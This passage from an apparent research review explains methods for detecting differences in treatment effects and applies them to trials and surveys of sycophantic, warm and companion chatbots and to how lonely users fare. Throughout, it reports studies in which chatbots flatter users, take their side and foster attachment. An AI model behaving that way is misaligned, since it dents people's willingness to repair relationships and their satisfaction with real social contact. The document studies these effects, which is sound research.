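An interaction test works when researchers already know which trait to test. For chatbots, the candidates include age, loneliness, number of friends, depression and previous chatbot use, and the important one may be a combination, such as being young and recently bereaved. Wager and Athey developed the causal forest to search for such patterns. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts people into small groups using a series of questions about them ("Over 60?", "Fewer than two close friends?"). In the first version they describe, a computer builds each tree as follows.

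1. Draw a random subsample of the trial participants and divide it into two halves.
2. Use the outcomes of the first half to choose the questions. At each step, pick the trait and cut-off that make the estimated effects in the resulting groups differ as much as possible. Stop when the groups, called leaves, are small, while keeping some treated and some untreated people from the second half in each.
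3. Discard the first half's estimates. Sort the second half into the leaves, and in each leaf subtract the mean outcome of the untreated people from that of the treated people.

The computer repeats this with thousands of subsamples. To estimate the effect on a 70-year-old widower with one close friend, it finds his leaf in every tree and averages those leaves' estimates. This average estimates $\tau(x)$ for people like him, and the effect on him may differ.

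Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it never uses the same person's outcome both to choose the questions and to estimate the effects. Suppose three lonely young men who got the assistant happened to have a terrible month for unrelated reasons. An algorithm that searches for large effects will tend to put them in a leaf of their own. If it then estimated the effect from the same three men, their bad luck would look like extreme susceptibility. Using different people to estimate the effect in that leaf avoids this bias. Honesty wastes less data than it seems to, because a person whose outcome helps choose the questions in one tree can help estimate the effects in another.

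Wager and Athey prove that, under certain conditions, a causal forest's estimates approach the true effects as the sample grows and that researchers can calculate valid confidence intervals for them. But the sample may have to be very large. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) applied a forest of 3,000 trees to trials in which students at the City University of New York received text messages and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. The 2017 trial had 25,167 students, and the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. The forest's estimates ranged from roughly no effect to 15 percentage points. To check them, the researchers measured how closely real differences in effect followed the predicted ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the predictions are worthless. The results ranged from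 0.55 to 0.79 across the 2017 trial and a larger one in 2018, which means that the forest had found real differences but exaggerated them.

### Sorting people by predicted effect

A method may be able to rank people by how strongly they are affected even if its estimates of the size of each person's effect are unreliable. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) uses such rankings to test whether effects differ between people, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. In a chatbot trial, the method would work like this.

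1. Split the participants at random into two halves.
2. Train any machine-learning model on the first half to predict how strongly the assistant affects a person with given traits, and then freeze the model.
3. Use the model to rank the people in the second half, and divide them into groups, for example four quarters from least to most affected.
4. Within each quarter, compare the people who got the assistant with those who didn't. This gives a sorted group average treatment effect for each quarter.
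5. Test whether the effects in the top and bottom quarters differ, and compare the two quarters' average age, loneliness and other traits.

If the model is useless, it sorts people into quarters more or less at random, and the effects in those quarters are similar. The study can then miss a real difference between users, but it shouldn't find one that doesn't exist.

The result still depends on how the first step divides the participants, and researchers might keep splitting until they get a result they like. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random splits and report the median estimate. They also double the median p-value (a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference), so a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if at least half of the splits give a p-value below 0.025.

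Athey and colleagues used a variant of this method on the financial-aid trials. In 2017, the half of students with the lowest predicted effects gained about five percentage points less from the reminders than the other half. Much of the difference arose because students who had dropped out by the time the reminders went out responded less. Dividing students by enrolment alone separated strong from weak responses about as well as the forest's predictions did.

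Flexible methods like these still need large samples. Imai and Li (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, warn that machine learning may miss real differences when a trial measures many traits in few people. If a trial asked 300 chatbot users 40 background questions and found no differences between them, that would be weak evidence that the users were affected equally.

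### Many tests and one lucky result

If an assistant affects everyone equally and researchers test 20 unrelated traits at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant moderator. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so researchers would test each trait at the 0.25% level. Detecting the difference of 0.1 with 80% power would then take about 24,000 people instead of 12,500.

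Preregistration also helps readers tell a planned test from a chance finding. Before they see any results, the researchers publish which groups they will compare and which group they expect to be affected more. In a survey of surgical trials that the CONSORT document cites, researchers had thought of 91% of the 54 reported subgroup analyses only afterwards.

*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes a trial that compared the drug clomethiazole with a placebo in 1,353 stroke patients and found no overall benefit (p = 0.649). However, the drug's effect differed significantly between patients with and without a particular stroke syndrome (interaction p = 0.038). Because the trial was negative overall, this result justifies another trial in patients with the syndrome but does not yet justify treating them with the drug. The same caution applies to a chatbot trial that finds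 no average harm but reports harm in a subgroup, for example anxious women under 30.

Chernozhukov and colleagues object that testing only preregistered groups discards useful information. A trial of cash payments to poor households in Kenya supports their objection. An earlier analysis tested traits chosen in advance, such as age, sex, marital status and education, and mostly found no differences in the payments' effects, though it had only moderate statistical power. A later analysis using a causal forest found large differences, with household size the most important trait by far. The researchers had preregistered the forest method, so they didn't have to guess which trait would matter. For chatbot studies, the best compromise seems to be naming two or three moderators that theory suggests and preregistering a search for others.

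### Evidence that two groups are alike

An interaction test with 10% power to detect a difference between users will miss it 90% of the time. A null result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that the assistant affects everyone equally, although researchers often draw that conclusion. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends a test that can support the absence of a meaningful effect.

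The researchers first decide on the smallest difference they would care about. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with back pain start to report feeling slightly better when their pain falls by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, so doctors can treat smaller differences as unimportant. Suppose the threshold for a loneliness scale is 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of +0.1 or more and the other to reject −0.1 or less. If both succeed, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and +0.1.

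A trial of 784 people is too small to pass that test. Even if the estimated difference were zero, its interval would run from −0.24 to +0.24. If the two groups really are alike, a trial needs about 13,700 people to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, slightly more than it needs to detect a true difference of 0.1.

Researchers can also weigh evidence for no difference with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. To calculate one, they have to specify how large a difference they would expect if one existed. Suppose they describe the possible differences by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a trial of 784 people finds exactly no difference, the data are 1.7 times as probable under "no difference" as under that alternative, which is very weak evidence. The same finding in a trial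 of 12,544 people gives a factor of 5.7.

A Bayes factor depends heavily on the alternative chosen. If the researchers widened the bell curve to a standard deviation of 1, the small trial's factor would rise from 1.7 to 7.1. The result would look much more convincing, mainly because "no difference" would then be compared with huge differences that nobody expected. Readers should check what a Bayes factor compares "no difference" with before relying on it.

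### The worst off may not be the most affected

The people at highest risk may not be those who respond most to an intervention, and the financial-aid trial gives an unusually clear example. Targeting by risk, which means choosing the people predicted to do worst, is still common because it doesn't require an experiment.

Athey and colleagues asked which students the university should remind to file if it could remind only half of them. Choosing the students least likely to file would have been worse than choosing at random. It would have raised the overall filing rate from 36.5% to around 38.5%, less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone, while reminding a random half would have achieved half of that gain.

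| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file without one | under a third |
| Random half | 50% |
| Largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects according to a simpler model | about 75% |

In the simpler model, a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount. If the multiplier is 1.3, a student with a 50% chance of filing rises to 56.5%, but a student with a 5% chance rises only to 6.4%. Many of the students least likely to file were probably too far from filing for a text message to make a difference. The simpler model outperformed the forest because it had much less to estimate, but it could do badly where effects follow a different pattern.

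Poverty programmes face the same problem. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied 4,749 households eligible for cash payments in Kenya. They predicted how much each household would consume without the money and how much the money would increase its consumption. Then they compared the most deprived half of households with the most affected half, two groups that partly overlap. Consumption per person without the payments was 45% lower in the most deprived half, but the increase in household consumption from the payments was 64% larger in the most affected half. Larger households tended to gain more and to be less deprived, while households headed by young or old people were more often deprived.

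That doesn't settle who should get the money, because an extra dollar may matter more to a poorer household. Haushofer and colleagues represent this with a welfare function that rises more slowly as people become better off. For example, if welfare is the logarithm of the well-being score from the first section, a small gain is worth 1.5 times as much to somebody at 50 as to somebody at 75. It is then better to protect the worse-off person unless the other would gain more than 1.5 times as many points. In the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the decision-maker has an extremely strong preference for redistribution.

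This pattern doesn't always hold. The Kenyan payments improved an index of food security about as much for the most deprived households as for the most affected ones, and Haushofer and colleagues cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no trade-off. Both experiments also concern benefits, while the question about chatbots is mainly about harm. Still, a company that gives extra protection to its loneliest users is assuming that the assistant harms them more or that the safeguard helps them more, and their loneliness alone doesn't establish either.

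### Rare harms, missing people and short trials

Even a large, well-designed trial can fail to detect the worst harms if they are rare. Suppose an assistant lowers the well-being of one user in a thousand by three standard deviations and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average falls by 0.003 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 3.5 million people to detect that with 80% power. Counting crises directly works better, but if 1,000 people use the assistant and none has a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, or 300,000 people among 100 million users.

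The people most likely to suffer such harm may never enter the trial. Researchers have good reason to exclude someone who is suicidal or psychotic from an experiment with a sycophantic chatbot, and recruiting extra vulnerable people to increase statistical power raises a similar ethical problem. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* mentions the concern that oversized trials needlessly expose patients to experimental treatments. But a trial without suicidal people can't measure the assistant's effect on them. Wager and Athey's method can't estimate it either, because it needs both treated and untreated people with similar traits, and the trial would have neither. Leaving out the loneliest people also makes the remaining participants more alike in loneliness, so a real link between loneliness and harm becomes harder to detect.

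Short trials can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Among the HomeNet families, the early link between internet use and depressive symptoms later reversed. A chatbot could show the opposite pattern, comforting people in the first month but causing them to lose friends over the following year. Haushofer and colleagues estimated effects in Kenya over 21 months, and found that the average effect shrank somewhat but better-off households continued to gain more. The Dutch teenagers' susceptibility to social media was much less stable.

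Longer trials lose more participants. If the people the assistant upsets most stop answering questionnaires, those who remain will look healthier than the group that started, and the trial will understate the harm. Comparisons between groups will be even less reliable if isolated people drop out more often, as they might if they have nobody at home to remind them about the next survey.

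## Do experiments find that agreeable AI affects some users more?

Researchers have run several randomised trials of chatbots, lasting from one conversation to six weeks. In most of them, they looked for users who were more affected than others, and found few. But the trials tested different treatments, so a reassuring result for one may not hold for another. Two research teams tested sycophancy by comparing an assistant that took the user's side with one that didn't. Another made the same model warmer or colder. The rest compared different ways of using a chatbot, or compared a chatbot with something else, such as word games.

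### One sycophantic conversation

The largest effects appear in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum described earlier. Forum users had blamed the poster in every quarrel, but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum users. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had told the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of the participant's behaviour.

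Afterwards, everyone rated on a 7-point scale how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed these ratings.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
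| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels, but a full point is still a lot for one conversation. Both ratings depended on whose side the reply took. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either rating.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of sycophancy alone. The other chatbot disapproved of the user, so part of the gap may come from its disapproval making people feel less in the right. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval.

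They also tested whether demographics, personality and attitudes to AI changed the size of the effects. In the first experiment, sycophancy increased the feeling of being in the right more among people who liked AI (a coefficient of 0.30). In the second, it had a stronger effect on both ratings among people who thought the adviser was objective (0.72 for feeling in the right and −0.52 for repair).

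The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. People could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading the reply, so the researchers couldn't have measured that judgment beforehand as a user trait. Someone who already feels in the right will tend to find an agreeing adviser objective and a disagreeing one biased. That would produce the same statistical pattern even if trusting an adviser's objectivity made nobody more susceptible.

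Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible", not only people who are already vulnerable. The average effects support this because the participants were ordinary adults. But isolated people could be more susceptible, and the article reports no test of loneliness or number of friends. The live chat may also have left out isolated people. About half of the recruits could not take part because they couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, and people with few relationships may have fewer quarrels to recall.

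The experiments were also too small to reliably detect moderate differences between users. By a rough calculation, the researchers in the live chat experiment could reliably detect a difference in effect between two halves of the sample only if it exceeded about 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.65 points on the rating of being in the right. If the true effect had been 0.75 points in one half and 1.3 in the other, they would have missed the difference about a third of the time, and more often after correcting for the number of traits they tested.

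### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of social ties. The team includes researchers from the *Science* experiments and the earlier work on warm models. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none, with about 340 people per group.

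The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's views. All three were versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, so their style was roughly constant while their level of agreement varied. Participants had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

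People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contacts than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent no less time with other people, at least within three weeks. They were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller than in the neutral group.

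A change in people's standards could explain the lower satisfaction. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people may start to find it hard work to talk to a friend who has to ask questions or who sees the other side. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough.

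Another possible explanation is that the chatbot turned people against the friends and relatives they complained about. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,099 people and found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did. This may mean that some of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the disapproving chatbot, although the two teams asked different questions.

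The satisfaction result needs some caution because Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure. They also measured it weekly, while the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The result therefore shows that people were less satisfied after using a sycophantic chatbot than after using a neutral one, but not that they were less satisfied than people who used no chatbot.

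### Did agreement affect people with weak ties more?

Ibrahim and colleagues planned several tests of whether some users were affected more than others, and found no significant differences. In the three-week trial, the effects did not vary significantly with the strength of people's social networks, how agreeable their personalities were, or how much they already trusted AI advice. In the 592-person study, the effects did not vary significantly with how close people were to the person they would normally confide in. The researchers conclude that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties.

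This is the best evidence so far against the idea that isolated people are especially susceptible to sycophancy, but it is narrower than the conclusion suggests. The three-week trial tested whether people with weak ties responded differently only on its four primary outcomes. Satisfaction with social contact was not one of them, so the tests don't show whether it fell further among people with few friends. Three of the four primary outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above others) also showed no significant average effect. The clearest finding is therefore that people with weak ties did not differ detectably from others in how far they came to prefer the chatbot's advice.

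Even there, the trial could have missed a substantial difference. If each of the two groups had 340 people, split equally between those with weaker and stronger ties, the formula from the previous section implies that the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, twice the average effect. The table shows the chance of a significant result for three patterns, each with an average effect of 0.2.

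| Effect in the half with weaker ties | Effect in the other half | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 74% |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 97% |

The trial would almost certainly have detected an effect if sycophancy had strongly affected people with weak ties and slightly benefited the rest. It would probably have detected one if only people with weak ties had responded. But if they had responded three times as strongly as the others, it would have missed the difference about 75% of the time. These figures are approximate, and the actual analysis may have been more sensitive because the researchers measured preferences every week and may not have split participants into halves. If only the most isolated tenth of participants differed from the rest, the difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the trial to detect it reliably.

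Ibrahim and colleagues also write that sycophancy can have lasting effects "even on the median user". Their averages don't establish this, because a loss of 0.19 points in satisfaction could come from one person in five losing about a point and everyone else losing nothing. If those people were spread across every level of social ties, testing whether the effect varies with social ties would not reveal them.

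### People prefer the version that agrees

If people choose sycophantic assistants when they can, they will get more exposure to sycophancy than a trial gives them. In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call their choice objective.

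Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference. Participants rated sycophantic replies as 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source more. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. No trait the researchers tested significantly changed these preferences. People said they trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but the reply swayed their judgement just as much.

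These preferences make it doubtful that a settings menu would protect people. A "challenging" mode helps those who want to be challenged, but more than half of the participants in the choice study chose the sycophantic chatbot. Still, 45% did not, and each conversation lasted only three turns. Neither team reports whether lonely or isolated people were more likely to prefer sycophancy. If they were, they would encounter it more in daily life.

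### Warmth

A chatbot can also appeal to lonely people by acting like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this behaviour in Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and alter. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector made the model more personal and emotional, and more likely to claim experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

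In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the AI, ranging from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had only one session, for a total of 3,534 participants.

Using a warm version of the AI for four weeks, rather than a cold one, made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. Warmth changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health, which combined loneliness and social connectedness, by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out an average effect of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, which makes this null result much more informative than most others in the field.

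Warmth did make people more attached. Users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. But as the novelty wore off, the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. The appeal of sycophancy seems to last longer. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, whereas Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood as the weeks passed.

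Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder about the conversations ending. Warmth made this pattern more common, with about one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one.

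These figures don't necessarily reveal a susceptible minority, because the same extra cases could appear if everyone responded equally to warmth. The classification depends on whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell, even slightly. If warmth raised everyone's sadness by the same small amount, people whose sadness would otherwise have fallen slightly would show a slight rise instead, and some of them would move into the dependency group. The label is also based on a month of behaviour in a trial and isn't a clinical diagnosis.

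The trial did not cleanly separate warmth from sycophancy. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest. The trial used slightly less extreme settings, but participants given a warmer model probably also got more agreement. This makes it harder to tell whether warmth or agreement caused the attachment, but it makes the null result on health more useful. A month of brief chats with a friendlier and probably more sycophantic model did not make people lonelier on average.

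It is still unclear how the trial affected people who were already lonely. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and social connectedness beforehand, but the main article uses these scores only to adjust for people's starting points and does not report whether lonelier people responded differently. Judging from the width of its confidence intervals, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations between the effects on the lonelier and less lonely halves of the sample, which is much smaller than the three-week trial of sycophancy could detect. A causal forest could also search the same data for combinations of traits that predict different responses.

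### Using a chatbot at all

The remaining trials did not vary sycophancy, so they can only show whether some people respond more to chatbots in general.

Short sessions seem to make people feel better. Kirk and colleagues cite De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) for this benefit, and other researchers mention a laboratory study in which talking to a chatbot temporarily eased loneliness. The evidence for a lasting benefit is mixed. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

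Li reports in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, the thesis version of the research, that the trial was preregistered. The result fits the older evidence that the internet helped mainly by connecting people with each other. But with about 100 people in each group, the trial was far too small to show whether the chatbot helped the loneliest students more than others.

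*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested vulnerability directly in a small trial of Replika. For three weeks, 183 people either talked to the companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 who finished, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. It wasn't especially habit-forming either. Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it after the trial, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing the games.

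The researchers then used a computer to sort the Replika users into two groups by loneliness, social health, self-esteem, neuroticism and mental health conditions. The 31 vulnerable users did not report a significantly greater impact on their social lives than the other 47 (p = 0.40), but with groups this small, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. The measure of impact also ignored whether the effect was good or bad. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their relationships, and the researchers measured only how far each answer was from neutral. A group split between "very harmful" and "very helpful" would have counted as strongly affected, while a group that found Replika mildly harmful would have looked the same as one that found it mildly helpful.

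A wish for company mattered more than loneliness in this trial. People who wanted someone to talk to at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), while lonelier people did not. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger, mostly good effects on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn affects their social lives. But they did not experimentally vary the wish for company or how humanlike Replika seemed, and people who enjoy talking to Replika may both see it as more humanlike and describe it as more helpful.

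The trial with the most findings about individual differences is also one of the hardest to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or to speak with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare these nine conditions but can't show the effect of using ChatGPT itself. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but either change might have happened without the chatbot.

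Fang and colleagues found that some effects depended on people's starting point. Among people who began with high emotional dependence on the chatbot, those who used the more expressive voice instead of text, or who discussed personal topics, were less dependent at the end. But the researchers first measured dependence after people had used the chatbot for a week, so the conditions could already have affected this measurement.

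They also report that personal conversations reduced socialising among people who already socialised little (a coefficient of −0.04, p = 0.02). This is weak evidence that isolated people are more susceptible. With four outcomes and four comparisons between conditions, chance would produce about one such result at the 5% level. The negative coefficient is also puzzling, because it would normally mean that personal conversations reduced socialising more among people who started out more sociable. The researchers read the negative coefficients for dependence in that way.

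Their other findings about individuals concern which users ended up worse off. For example, people who tended to avoid their emotions were lonelier at the end, after adjusting for their loneliness at the start, and people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent. Because everyone used a chatbot, these traits may be signs of baseline risk that predict growing loneliness or dependence in any case. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day also ended up lonelier, but they chose how much time to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the loneliness.

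A chatbot can also be designed to encourage users to connect with other people. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to receive the app or go without it for six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also gained a little in positive mood and sense of belonging. Depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

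The benefits did not differ significantly by demographics or initial mental health after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. This is weak evidence that everyone benefited equally, because the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more between two halves of the sample. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The students without the app were given no other activity, so some of the benefit may come from taking part in something new.

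### How large a difference could remain?

The next table shows the same rough calculation for all seven trials. For each one, it gives the smallest difference in effect, in standard deviations, that the trial could detect with 80% power between two equal halves of its sample.

| Trial | Comparison | People compared | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | approving or disapproving chatbot | 800 | 0.40 |
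| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | sycophantic or neutral chatbot | about 680 | 0.43 |
| Kirk and colleagues | warm or cold chatbot | about 1,600 | 0.28 |
| Fang and colleagues | personal or open-ended chats | about 650 | 0.44 |
| Cachia and colleagues | well-being app or none | 486 | 0.51 |
| UBC | supportive chatbot or journal | about 200 | 0.79 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 155 | 0.90 |

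Adjusting for people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive, which is why Kirk and colleagues could probably detect 0.15 instead of 0.28. Even so, most of these thresholds exceed the average effects in the longer trials, which were typically 0.2 or less. Such a trial would usually detect greater harm to isolated people only if sycophancy harmed them greatly and left others unaffected or better off.

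The null results make it unlikely that agreeable AI harms only a vulnerable group and leaves ordinary users unaffected, at least for the traits and outcomes the researchers tested. If all the harm fell on a large group with weak social ties, Ibrahim and colleagues would probably have seen it in people's preference for the chatbot's advice. Cheng and colleagues also found clear effects in a general sample, so protecting only a vulnerable minority would leave out many affected people.

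But the null results aren't strong evidence that everyone is equally susceptible. The trials tested different traits against different treatments, so they don't count as repeated failures to find the same effect. Only one trial randomly varied sycophancy and reported a test of social ties. None of the sycophancy tests measured loneliness as a moderator, as far as the published articles show. It remains quite possible that there is a moderate difference, with isolated people responding two or three times as strongly as others. It is also quite possible that isolated people respond less strongly, as older research on talking to strangers online would suggest.

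The trials are even less informative about rare and severe harm, because they were too small to measure it. Most participants were students or paid volunteers from online panels who were well enough to finish a series of surveys.

Participants in these experiments also used the AI for short and fairly similar amounts of time. In Fang and colleagues' study, they averaged about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The experiments therefore miss most of the differences in exposure between users. Outside a trial, someone with nobody else to talk to can spend the whole evening with the chatbot that agrees with them most.

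## How do isolated people who use AI companions fare over time?

The longest of these trials lasted six weeks, but someone with nobody else to talk to may confide in a chatbot for years. Researchers mostly study such people by surveying those who already use AI companions. These surveys share HomeNet's problem, because users decide for themselves whether and how long to talk to a companion. The surveys also didn't measure how sycophantic each person's chatbot was, so their results concern companions in general.

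### The Character.AI survey

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created, including fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the service for more than a month. Robert Kraut, one of the researchers, had studied the HomeNet families in the 1990s.

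The researchers averaged participants' answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging into a well-being score from 1 to 7. Participants also reported how many relatives and how many friends they could talk to about private matters. Someone one standard deviation below the average had roughly one of each, so a "small network" in this survey doesn't mean complete isolation.

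People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to say that they used chatbots mainly for companionship. About 12% of all participants gave this answer, and the share rose by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in the number of confidants. People with smaller networks were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things, but they did not use chatbots more intensely overall. Network size was not significantly linked to companionship use when the researchers identified such use from participants' descriptions of their chatbots or from the chat histories that 237 participants donated.

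Those who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensely. The gap was only 0.22 points in a model that adjusted for network size instead of intensity of use, so the estimate depends heavily on which users are compared. The gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensely and among those who disclosed more to them. But neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship users by how people described their chatbots.

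### Did companionship go with worse outcomes for isolated people?

Stanford HAI's announcement *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) links intense chatbot use to poor well-being among people with small social networks, especially those who mainly wanted companionship. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory did the research, said that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

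The May 2026 revision of the paper does not support the claim about isolated people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the well-being gap between companionship users and others depended on network size, and found no significant interaction (0.07, p = 0.51). The estimate implies a gap of 0.29 points among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.15 points among those whose networks were one standard deviation larger, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

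The researchers also looked for evidence that there was no interaction. They calculated a Bayes factor of 6.55 in favour of no interaction, and an equivalence test rejected any interaction larger than 0.10, the smallest they considered meaningful.

That test was less strict than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from −0.14 to 0.28, which extends beyond the limit of 0.10, so the interval and the limit must be on different scales. The test statistic implies a limit of about 0.4 points of well-being for each standard deviation of network size. That is nearly twice the average gap of 0.22, so the test rules out only a very large interaction. At the upper end of the interval, companionship users with small networks would score half a point below other users with small networks, while those with large networks would score about the same as their peers. Only about 130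 people named companionship as their main use, too few for a more precise estimate.

### The interaction that did appear

The survey did find a clear interaction between network size and the intensity of chatbot use for any purpose (−0.11, p < 0.001). The table shows the model's estimates for four kinds of user, in points above or below the average well-being score. "Light" and "heavy" use are one standard deviation below and above average intensity.

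| | Light use | Heavy use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
| Large network | +0.37 | +0.65 | +0.28 |

Heavy users reported higher well-being than light users, and the difference was larger among people with small social networks. In that group, well-being was 0.36 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity of use, compared with 0.14 points among people with large networks. This looks like social compensation, the old hypothesis that people with few ties gain most.

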